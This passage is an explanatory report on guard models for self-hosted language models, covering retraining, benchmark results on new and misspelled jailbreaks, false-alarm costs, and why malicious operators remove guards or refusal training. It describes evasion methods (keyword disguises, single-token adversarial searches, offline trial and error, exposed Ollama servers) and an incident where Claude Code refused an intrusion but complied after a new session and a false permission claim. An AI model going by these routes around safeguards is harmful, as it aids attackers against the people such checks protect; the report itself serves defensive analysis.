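Some operators have no graphics card to spare for a guard. In distillation, a large teacher model labels examples, and a much smaller student model learns to reproduce the labels. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher and trained several students to sort prompts into seven categories of harm.

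The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. One student, a DistilBERT model with 66 million parameters, took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop CPU. It caught 77.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for the teacher, but its false-positive rate was 10.3%, compared with 4.8%. Another student, with 0.5 billion parameters, caught fewer harmful prompts than the teacher (70.8%) but had a lower false-positive rate (3.8%).

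Distillation alone doesn't fix a missed attack. If the teacher labels a coded fraud request "safe", the student learns to let it through, so the clinic would have to correct the label by hand. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had a similar problem when the teacher marked some requests safe in two public collections that contain only harmful ones. For each mislabeled request, they consulted a smaller guard, then the category suggested by the original dataset, and dropped the request if neither gave a usable label.

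Rare examples also need extra weight in training. Self-harm was the scarcest category, with about 1,300 prompts. When the researchers stopped giving scarce categories more weight, recall across all harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0% in one of their smallest student models. Similarly, a few dozen examples of a new attack could have too little effect on training when mixed with tens of thousands of older ones, unless the clinic adds variants or gives the new examples more weight.

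The study excluded jailbreak detection, so it shows how much work it takes to retrain a small guard but not how well the retrained guard stops new attacks. Later rounds take less work because the clinic can reuse the old labels. At the reported speed of 3.4 prompts per second, the teacher could label 6,000 new examples in about half an hour.

### What operators and publishers each lack

Hardware and general training data are probably not the main obstacles for a local operator. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found about 75,000 suitable prompts in 15 public sources whose licences allow commercial use. Adding sources restricted to non-commercial use hardly improved their results.

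Examples of the new attack are harder to get. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can identify successful attacks afterwards, even if it can't block them at the time. Since the guard's verdicts don't show which attacks it missed, the clinic could run a larger, slower model over the day's answers each night and have staff read the ones it flags. This might catch attacks that a prompt check misses, because a base model may answer a disguised request in plain language.

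Someone at the clinic also has to label the examples, run the training and judge whether the new guard is good enough. They have to repeat this work whenever the publisher releases a new version, since a LoRA correction or a head fits only the guard it was trained on. A large hospital may have staff who can do this. A hobbyist might have the skill but no attacks to train on, and a small clinic may have neither.

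The publisher has the staff and the original training data but doesn't see the attacks. Meta hasn't released its in-house safety datasets for the first Llama Guard, according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024). An operator who fine-tunes the guard therefore can't mix in the original examples to preserve its old abilities. The operator can instead use public data or the old guard's verdicts on ordinary messages, although training on those verdicts would also preserve the guard's mistakes.

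Retraining locally has one security advantage, because attackers can't download the clinic's copy and test attacks on it in private. Finding an attack that passes the retrained guard may take repeated attempts on the clinic's live chatbot, and those attempts appear in its log. The advantage is limited because attacks developed against the public guard may still work.

Even quick retraining happens only after the first attacks have succeeded. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many answers to cause serious damage. A clinic can probably recover from one convincing fraud message, but if a single answer could help someone build a weapon, retraining the guard the following week would be too late.

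### Sharing attack examples and retrained parts

Operators could notice attacks sooner by pooling what they find. Suppose each clinic has a 2% chance per week of noticing a particular attack. A clinic on its own would take 50 weeks on average to notice it. If 50 clinics share their findings and their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance each week (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one of them notices the attack, and the average wait falls to less than two weeks.

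Operators can build a training set or a file of known attacks from material that researchers already share. Qi and colleagues trained DARWIN-Guard on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless ones from OR-Bench, two public collections, and released their code and the finished guard. Peng and colleagues published their attacks, defences and test scripts. With *LlamaFirewall*, Meta invited other developers to work with it on the new risks from agents. But a research dataset doesn't include attacks invented after it was collected, so WildJailbreak, which dates from 2024, won't contain last week's jailbreaks.

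Operators may not install a retrained guard even after it is released. The page for DARWIN-Guard showed 117 downloads in a month. Li and colleagues list 5.31 million downloads for Llama Guard 3 as of July 2026, though that figure may cover a longer period.

Sharing fresh attacks has risks that sharing a written rule mostly avoids. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and the log it comes from may contain patients' details. Clinics could share a trained head instead. At two bytes per parameter, a head for Llama Guard 3 is about half a megabyte, small enough to email, and it doesn't contain the attack in readable form. Every recipient would need the same version of the guard and would have to trust that the sender hadn't trained the head to ignore certain messages.

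A company that installs and maintains chatbots for many clinics may be in the best position to retrain a guard. With the clinics' permission, it could look for attacks in all their logs, retrain one guard and install it at every clinic. But the more it depends on reading those logs centrally, the more the clinics give up the privacy that self-hosting provides.

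## How well guards catch new attacks, and what they cost to run

However an operator updates a guard, someone will eventually send it an attack that nobody used to build or test it. Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well it will catch such attacks, because its developers may have trained it on the same or very similar prompts. A better test includes prompts written after the guard was finished.

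### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most presented a request as research, business or security work.

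Accuracy, the share of prompts a guard classifies correctly, was lower on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that operators who expect new attacks may do better with a guard like Granite Guardian, despite its lower overall score.

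Accuracy is hard to compare across the two sets because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls when there are fewer of them, even if it catches the same share of attacks. Recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, avoids this problem and can be estimated from Young's totals. For example, Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 new prompts correctly, at most 10 of them harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful new prompts. It therefore caught about 718 to 728 of the 800 harmful public prompts.

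The same calculation for five of the guards gives these ranges:

| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Recall, public | Recall, new | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |
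| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |

Recall fell sharply on the new attacks for the first three guards. It showed no clear drop for the last two, so Llama Guard 3's 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts. But Llama Guard 3 missed about four in five attacks in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many new attacks as the 5B model and raised about a third as many false alarms, so it looks like the better choice even though its accuracy fell further.

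The 5B model also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and in one case it wrote a fake news article. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the prompt in 13.6% of its responses. Young warns that a guard can become a source of harmful content this way, but users would see that content only if the application displayed the guard's output.

The more practical problem is that a guard may return no clear verdict. Young reports that the 5B model correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and let through only 12.5%, which suggests that it gave neither verdict on over a third of them. An application that blocks every message without a clear "safe" verdict would have stopped most of the harmful prompts.

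### Reasons for the drop

Young used only 145 new prompts and gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, Qwen3Guard would classify only 42% of the new prompts correctly, so its fall from 91.0% can't be due to chance. But the margin makes it hard to rank guards with similar scores, such as WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B.

A bigger concern is what Young counted as harmful. In one example, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for a refund after the return period has ended. In another, someone asks what a company does to detect gradual damage to its machinery. Few hazard taxonomies prohibit either request, so a guard that lets them through may be applying its policy correctly. The guards' publishers might not agree with the labels on the new prompts, even though the people who labelled them agreed closely with each other. Young also acknowledges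 that the study may be biased towards styles of attack that were expected to succeed.

Developers may have trained their guards on the public benchmarks, but Young says the results can't prove it. The public prompts may be easier, since a direct request to write malware is more obviously harmful than a question framed as security research. A cleaner test would keep the model and the test prompts the same and change only the training data.

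*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a jailbreak classifier based on Google's Gemma 2 2B. After training on four public collections, the classifier had an F1 of 79.5% on prompts from five others. Its F1 on the same test rose to 99.7% when it was trained on a mixture of all nine. The mixture may have included some of the test prompts, which is the kind of contamination Young suspects. The comparison shows that training on the collections used in a test can produce a large gap in scores, but not that this caused Qwen3Guard's gap.

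Performance dropped even more for simpler classifiers on unfamiliar collections. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, classifies prompts mainly by how often certain words and strings of characters appear. Its recall fell from 95.9% on familiar collections to 26.0% on unfamiliar ones. It also labelled 72.2% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* similarly attributes some defences' failures on new attacks to developers tuning them on a narrow range of jailbreaks.

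These tests measure how a guard performs before anyone has updated it for a new attack. Retraining can recover much of the lost recall, as it did in the Rapid Response experiment, but the operator is exposed to the attack until then.

### Misspelled and disguised requests

A new attack can be simple. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guards and two versions of a general-purpose model for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They started with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, then altered the wording. The table shows how many of the unsafe prompts each guard missed in their original form, and how many it missed when an attacker could choose the most effective of several misspelled versions.

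| Guard | Original prompts missed | Misspelled prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 48 |

Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6 and 13 prompts with any single kind of misspelling, but 30 when the attacker could choose the best way to disguise the keywords, so an attacker gains a good deal from trying several. Simple codes reliably got past every guard. Bassani and Sanchez warn that the original prompts were very obviously unsafe, and that guards may do worse on subtler ones.

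Misspellings and disguised keywords did little to stop the Granite Guardian models from catching harmful prompts, but the models also flagged many safe prompts altered in the same way. Bassani and Sanchez think the models learned to treat disguised keywords as a sign of danger even in harmless messages. That could be a problem for a clinic whose patients type quickly on their phones or write in a second language. Correcting the spelling before a message reaches the guard may reduce these false alarms, and an operator can do this without changing the guard.

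Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 1% of the original prompts in this test but about four-fifths of the harmful prompts in Young's. Much of the difference is probably because most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks. Majhi and colleagues found that the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on jailbreak collections. They attribute this to its taxonomy, which has no category for text that only tells a model to ignore its instructions. An operator who relies on Llama Guard could add a jailbreak detector for prompts and use the guard to check the base model's answers, where any harmful content would be visible.

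### Finance, medicine and law

Some harmful requests are recognisable only to someone who knows the field. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with deception. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law, along with harmless ones that use similar terms. GPT-4o wrote the prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and three other language models labelled them.

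Choi and colleagues also trained a guard, ExpGuard, for these fields. The table compares its F1 with three general guards' scores. The first column shows the average over six public benchmarks, and the second covers all three fields.

| Guard | Public benchmarks | Specialised prompts | Medical prompts | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4% | 17.3% | 38.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
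| WildGuard 7B | 84.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% | 62.8% |
| ExpGuard 7B | 85.7% | 93.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |

WildGuard did as well on specialised prompts as on general ones, so unfamiliar terms aren't a problem for every general guard. ShieldGemma did very badly, probably in part because its few categories don't cover fraud or unqualified professional advice, both of which appear in the test. Among the general guards, WildGuard was better at checking medical prompts and Llama Guard 3 at checking medical answers. A clinic that compared them on prompts alone could pick the wrong guard for checking answers.

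ExpGuard had an advantage because its developers made its specialised training data in much the same way as the test data. Without that training data, its F1 on specialised prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's.

Some labels are also debatable. The dataset marks a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, though the accompanying explanation says the practice isn't always illegal. People with professional experience checked only the financial part of the test, so the medical scores are less certain.

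### Guards as part of a whole system

An attack that gets past the guard can still fail if the base model refuses it. The best measure of a guard is therefore how much it changes the answers users receive. In 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compared Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard 3. On English prompts, checking only the responses reduced harmful answers by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. Checking prompts as well reduced harmful answers by 86% but increased false refusals by 102%.

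These are relative changes. If the base model alone gave 100 harmful answers and wrongly refused 20 harmless requests, the response check would reduce harmful answers to 25 and raise wrongful refusals to 25. Adding the prompt check would reduce harmful answers further, to 14, but raise wrongful refusals to about 40. Meta tested its own guard on its own benchmarks, so the guard may do less well elsewhere.

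Young cites a still larger effect for WildGuard, which reduced successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4% when its developers used it as a live filter, but it caught at most 44% of the harmful prompts in Young's new set. Both figures can be true because the attacks were different and a base model refuses some of the prompts a guard misses. Still, an operator can't assume that a new attack will succeed only 2.4% of the time.

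Cognetti and Krishnamachari's 2026 test is more recent and also covers a whole system. But they used a general-purpose model as the filter, so it doesn't show how well a dedicated open guard would do in its place.

### Rehearsing against an open guard

Anyone can inspect an open guard, which is how independent researchers found these weaknesses. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Operators and other developers can also work on fixes for an open guard without waiting for its publisher.

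Attackers can download an open guard's weights and practise their attacks offline. Bassani and Sanchez used the guards' internal calculations to search for short additions to a prompt that would change the verdict. Adding a single token changed the guards' verdict 44.5% of the time on average. This kind of search is much harder against a hosted guard, because its provider doesn't release the weights.

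Even simple trial and error is easier offline. If each variant of an attack has an independent 1% chance of passing the guard, an attacker who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 0.4 seconds per prompt, testing all 300 takes two minutes. On a hosted service, the same search would leave almost 300 flagged requests in the provider's log.

Many operators also seem to use the same few guards. According to Bassani and Sanchez, the Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guard downloads from Hugging Face on February 1, 2025, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone for 56%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, but they suggest that an attacker who tests attacks against one guard can prepare for a large share of deployments.

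Keeping a guard's weights secret gives only partial protection. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett et al., 2025) found that attackers could use open models offline to make their attacks on closed guards more successful. An operator using an open guard can also gain some secrecy by keeping its written policy private, since attackers would have to guess the wording when practicing their attacks.

### Delay, memory and hardware

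A guard uses time and hardware on every request, including harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, calls this a "tax on every request" in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The company partnered on the comparison with NVIDIA, which publishes several of the guards tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. According to the company, an application can often hide the delay of a prompt check by running it alongside the base model, but a response check may delay the answer.

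Holding back an answer until it is complete can delay the user much more than the guard's own processing. If a base model takes eight seconds to finish an answer, a guard that needs the complete text makes the user wait those eight seconds plus the guard's processing time.

Majhi and colleagues measured the delay of several guards on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. The memory figures below count two bytes per parameter and exclude the working memory each request needs.

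| Guard | Memory for weights | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 GB | 41 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5 GB | 60 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 5 GB | 65 ms |
| WildGuard 7B | 14 GB | 418 ms |

WildGuard is slower partly because it is larger, and probably also because it writes three judgments instead of one. A guard that reasons before giving its verdict writes even more. Artificial Analysis also measured delay with one request at a time, on newer NVIDIA hardware. A clinic's delays could be longer than in either test if its graphics card is slower or several patients send messages at once.

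Much smaller guards are available. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of encoder models, which process the whole text and score it directly instead of generating a verdict token by token. The versions made for small devices have fewer than 100 million parameters, so their weights take up less than 0.2 GB. In tests by Stepanov and Smechov, who built the models, the median delay was below 30 ms for texts of 1,024 tokens, and below 10 ms for the smallest model.

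Some classifiers don't need a graphics card. A support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, was the fastest that Majhi and colleagues tested on an ordinary processor, at 3.4 ms per prompt. They estimate that it would cost less than $0.20 per million requests on a rented server, compared with $13.54 for the Gemma classifier. Actual costs would probably be higher, because they measured speed on more powerful machines than the ones they priced.

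For a small operator, the main expense is keeping a machine available. At that estimate's rate of $1.006 an hour, a rented graphics card costs about $734 a month however many messages it checks. If the clinic receives 100,000 requests a month, WildGuard's prompt checks would take an A100 less than 12 hours. The clinic could avoid the rent by running the guard on a card it already owns, if that card has enough memory for both the guard and the base model.

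Majhi and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier to save money. Their pipeline applies simple text patterns, then LightGBM on an ordinary processor, and sends only uncertain cases to a model on a graphics card. The share of prompts reaching the graphics card was 1.9% on familiar attacks and 20.3% on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar attacks, this extra step raised F1 only from 43.5% to 57.3%, because LightGBM had already confidently classified so many attacks as safe. An operator who uses a cheap first check should therefore also have the stronger guard examine a random sample of the messages the first check lets through, to have a chance of noticing new attacks.

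Even a small model can be slow without a graphics card. The last model in this pipeline has only 130 million parameters and took 24 ms on a graphics card, but almost 1.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Operators need to measure delay on the machine they plan to use.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate guard can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. Take a service that receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and uses a guard with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

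- The guard catches 80 harmful requests and misses 20.
- It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 1,998.
- Of its 2,078 flags, fewer than 4% are correct.

The guard raises about 25 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. At one minute per flagged message, a staff member would need almost 35 hours to read them all. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. The actual false-positive rate could easily be higher than 2%. At the 8.8% that Young measured for Qwen3Guard, the guard would flag about 8,800 harmless requests.

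How often a guard's flags are correct depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. Artificial Analysis notes that about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users of a public chatbot, are toxic. At that rate, 7,000 of 100,000 requests would be harmful. The guard in the example would catch 5,600 of them and raise 1,860 false alarms, so three-quarters of its flags would be correct. A clinic probably receives a far smaller share of harmful requests than a public chatbot that people visit partly to test its limits.

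False alarms at a rate of 2% per harmless message also affect more than 2% of users. If the errors are independent, a patient who sends 20 harmless messages has about a one in three chance of having at least one blocked (1 − 0.98²⁰).

The guard catches 80 harmful requests but prevents fewer than 80 harmful answers, because the base model would have refused some of those requests anyway. If the base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its mistakes are independent of the guard's, the guard prevents 8 harmful answers. It then blocks about 250 harmless messages for each harmful answer it prevents.

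This gives an honest operator a reason to loosen the guard or remove it. Patients complain when the chatbot refuses an ordinary question, but the clinic gets no credit for the harmful answers the guard prevents. Staff may raise the threshold, delete the category that causes the most complaints, or log flagged messages without blocking them. If the complaints continue, they may turn the guard off. Any of these changes can reopen a weakness that an earlier update closed. Updates can also lead to more complaints, because a guard made stricter to stop a new attack often flags more harmless messages, as Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 did.

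A second check can remove many false alarms while keeping most of the protection. Suppose the clinic sends only the 2,078 flagged messages to a slower, more accurate guard, which confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The clinic would then block 72 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones, and the slower guard would run on only about 2% of the messages. The improvement would be smaller if both guards tended to make the same mistakes.

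The operator can also choose a milder response to a flag. Artificial Analysis recommends favouring recall in clinical tools, where a single miss may be unacceptable, but a clinic doesn't need the same threshold for every category. It could set a low threshold for self-harm and respond by adding a crisis line's number to the normal answer, and block only high scores in categories such as weapons. Patients wrongly flagged for self-harm would then still get their questions answered.

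## Why a malicious operator leaves the guard out

An honest operator may loosen a guard because it blocks too many harmless questions, but a malicious operator has reason to remove it because it blocks the harmful answers they want. Improving the guard doesn't stop malicious operators, because they aren't running it.

Ordinary security patches mostly avoid this problem because they protect the people who install them. When the clinic patches its web server, the clinic itself becomes safer. A guard update on a fraudster's laptop would protect the people the fraudster plans to cheat, but only the fraudster can install it.

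### The omission argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The guard is a separate program from the base model.
2. The base model works without it.
3. The operator decides which programs run.
4. An operator who wants harmful output gains nothing from having it blocked.

If all four premises are true, the guard will usually be missing where the operator intends misuse. Preventing this requires making at least one of them false.

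The first premise depends on how the developer builds the system. Refusal training, for example, puts the safeguard in the base model's weights, so there is no separate program to remove. But then nobody can update the safeguard without changing the base model.

The second premise would be false if the base model needed the guard to work. A developer could train the model to answer only prompts that carry the guard's approval, but someone with the weights can retrain it to ignore that requirement. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model would be more effective, because the model would then have little harmful information to give even without a guard.

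The third premise is false when someone else controls the machine. An employer can restrict what its staff install, and a company that rents out servers can close a customer's account. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation it accused of spreading disinformation with generative AI. According to the news site CyberScoop, the Treasury said the centre built its own server "to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity". Hosting companies can therefore hinder some operators, but not those with their own hardware. A compressed 7B model takes up about 4 GB, so many ordinary laptops can run one.

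The fourth premise has an exception, because a malicious operator may want a filter for its own purposes. A propaganda network, for example, could use one to catch articles in which the model has left a stray comment about being an AI. That filter would enforce the network's policy but wouldn't protect the public.

### Two views of external safeguards

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and none of them concerns output filters. They included only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users can't trivially disable. Users can easily turn filters off, and hosted models use filters too. The researchers add that the strategies they left out may still be crucial.

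The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees that safeguards outside the weights "can be trivially disabled". But the institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends them, among other tools, because they can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated people from misusing a model, and give developers parts to build into their own products.

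The two positions are compatible because Casper and colleagues wanted to identify research problems specific to open weights, while the institute was advising on how to reduce risk with whatever is available. The positions aren't fully independent, since several of the paper's 22 authors work at the institute.

Whether a guard is useful therefore depends on who wants the harmful answer and who controls the guard. The table shows how this applies in four cases.

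| Case | Who wants the harmful answer | Who controls the guard | What a guard update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal running a model alone | The operator | The operator | Nothing |
| A hostile user of the clinic's chatbot | A user | The clinic | Blocks the attacks it recognises |
| An outsider using an exposed server | A stranger | The server's owner | Nothing, if the stranger can reach the base model directly |
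| A novice who keeps the default setup | Sometimes the operator | The installer's developer, until the novice changes the setup | Helps if the installer includes a guard and updates it |

### A criminal running a model alone

The best-documented case involves CopyCop, a Russian influence network connected to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future reports that the network created at least 200 websites that year, most of them posing as news outlets. It concludes that CopyCop very likely runs modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, with their safety training weakened or removed.

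The evidence is circumstantial but comes from several sources. Some of CopyCop's articles contained replies from the model to its operator, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. A French television interview with the American in Moscow who very likely runs the network showed a script for restarting Ollama. At a meeting in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russian views and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. Recorded Future is less certain about the exact model, which it inferred partly from the relative popularity of modified versions.

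Llama Guard 3 has categories for defamation and elections, so it might have flagged some of this material. But the network had chosen its models to avoid such restrictions, so it had no reason to add the guard, and a better version of Llama Guard would have made no difference.

Running a modified model locally also has drawbacks. Recorded Future thinks the modifications may have made CopyCop's models worse at following instructions, which would help explain the stray replies in its articles. These mistakes gave investigators evidence they might not have had if CopyCop had used a more capable model.

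Criminals also sell access to chatbots that answer harmful requests, often under the name WormGPT. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes some built on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and others built on Grok, which xAI hosts. A researcher told the outlet that xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' system prompts and cut off their access. Nobody can do that to a seller who runs Mixtral on a private server. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that criminals increasingly use models without safety restrictions, though they also jailbreak legitimate ones.

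Some criminals still use hosted models. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. In one intrusion, Claude refused to continue after recognising that it was working on a live system without confirmed permission. It complied when the attacker started a new session and claimed to have permission.

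Anthropic's safeguards failed in that case, but the attacker could not remove them from Anthropic's service. Any improvement Anthropic makes to them applies to the attacker's next session, whether or not the attacker wants it. The argument that a malicious operator will leave the guard out therefore applies only to misuse on machines the attacker controls. The share of misuse on such machines may grow as open models improve, because attackers will give up less by avoiding hosted ones.

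### A hostile user of an honest company's chatbot

A fraudster who uses the clinic's chatbot to write a fake payment request can choose the prompt but can't edit the application or switch off the guard. The clinic wants the guard to work, so the argument that a malicious operator would leave it out doesn't apply. If the clinic installs an update that detects the attack, the fraudster has to find another way past the guard.

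A blocked fraudster may switch to another model. Many can write a convincing request for $40, including one the fraudster runs at home. Blocking the fraudster keeps the clinic from helping with the fraud and gives staff a warning in the log, but the patients may still receive the message.

The guard prevents more harm when the attacker needs something that only the clinic's chatbot has. If the chatbot can look up appointments, a fraudster might try to make it reveal when another patient is coming in. An attacker might also try to make it cancel appointments or give a patient dangerous advice in the clinic's name. A private model can't do any of these things. A clinic with limited staff time should probably test its guard on such attacks first, and limit what the chatbot can look up in case the guard fails.

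### An outsider on someone else's server

An honest operator can have a working guard and still leave the base model open to strangers. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Anyone who finds the server can then use the model unless the operator adds access controls.

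If the clinic exposes its base model's server, a stranger can send requests directly to it, bypassing the application that calls the guard. The guard never receives these requests, so it can't log them, and no update to the guard can block them.

Security companies have observed outsiders doing this. Sysdig (2026) reports that on June 12 someone used a misconfigured Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool, with the server's model doing the reasoning. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a similar attempt on March 19, 2026, in which someone connected an Ollama server to a framework of more than 150 hacking tools. These incidents show that a model's operator and the person misusing it can be strangers. Two incidents are too few to show how common the problem is, and both companies sell security products.

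The clinic can fix this by closing the outside connection or requiring a password. It could also put the guard in front of the base model's server, so that every request passes through it, but a guard trained on harmful conversations may not recognise each step of a hacking tool as harmful. Network controls are therefore more important here, and they also keep the clinic from paying for the stranger's computing time.

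Some owners of exposed servers don't want safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard system prompts that removed safety instructions. These owners would leave out a guard too, even if they do nothing harmful with the language model themselves.

### A novice who keeps the default setup

A novice may run whatever the installer provides without knowing that it includes a guard. The novice can remove the guard, so the third premise is true in principle, but in practice the installer's developer has decided whether to use one. If the installer includes a guard and keeps it updated, the novice can receive a fix without doing anything.

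A guard helps most when the harm is unplanned. A teenager might ask a local chatbot about a dangerous challenge on impulse, and the guard could respond with a warning instead of instructions. Someone in a crisis might see a helpline number. Neither is likely to look for a way to disable the guard first.

A guard helps less against a novice who is determined to get the answer. Cisco Talos describes models without safety restrictions as "quite easy to find", so the novice can switch to one of those without understanding how the guard works. The guard still makes misuse less convenient, and some people will give up, but it is unlikely to stop someone willing to work on the problem for an evening.

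None of this happens unless the installer includes a guard. A novice who downloaded only Meta's files for Muse Glimmer, for example, had no guard to leave in place.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training is part of the base model, so a malicious operator can't leave it out as they can a guard. But they can remove it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, found this was possible for all 21 open-weight models it tested.

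An operator doesn't need the skill to modify a model, because other people share modified copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of open models with altered safety behavior. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of the unsafe requests tested, and the modified ones complied with substantially more.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face without effective safety restrictions, which suggests that anyone looking for an unrestricted model has plenty to choose from. People had downloaded 25 of them more than a million times each. These downloads are weak evidence of criminal intent, because the list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that many developers use as a starting point for their own.

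Filtering the training data is harder to undo. The developer tries to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching it to withhold that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They searched the training documents for terms on a blocklist. In one version of the filter, they removed every document with at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, they used a small classifier to check flagged documents in the final stage and restored the ones it classified as harmless.

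That classifier does much the same job as a guard, but it checks the training documents once instead of every message. By the time an operator downloads the model, the filtering is finished and there is no program to switch off. The filtering also takes less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics but about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on those topics, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training did.

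The study behind this result tested only small models, covered only biology, and measured knowledge with harmless substitute questions. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied such information.

Other findings on filtering are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, says Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one form of filtering did not work. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is also unclear whether a developer can filter out offensive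 hacking without losing the knowledge needed for defence.

Filtering would therefore have done little to stop CopyCop or the fake payment request, because a model that can write ordinary news articles and payment requests can also write false ones. Filtering is more promising for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, where a single answer can also do the most damage.

The table compares the two safeguards in the weights with a guard.

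| Safeguard | How a malicious operator avoids it | How a publisher improves it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Doesn't run it | Releases a new guard, which operators choose whether to install |
| Refusal training | Modifies the model or downloads a modified copy | Releases a new base model |
| Filtered training data | Adds the missing knowledge or uses an unfiltered model | Trains a new base model on better-filtered data |

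Safeguards in the weights are harder for an operator to avoid than a separate guard, but they take longer to change. If a model trained on filtered data turns out to know something dangerous, the developer can't fix it quickly, and operators can keep the old copy. A developer that filters its data therefore still has a reason to release a guard for honest operators.

### How much harm a guard update can reach

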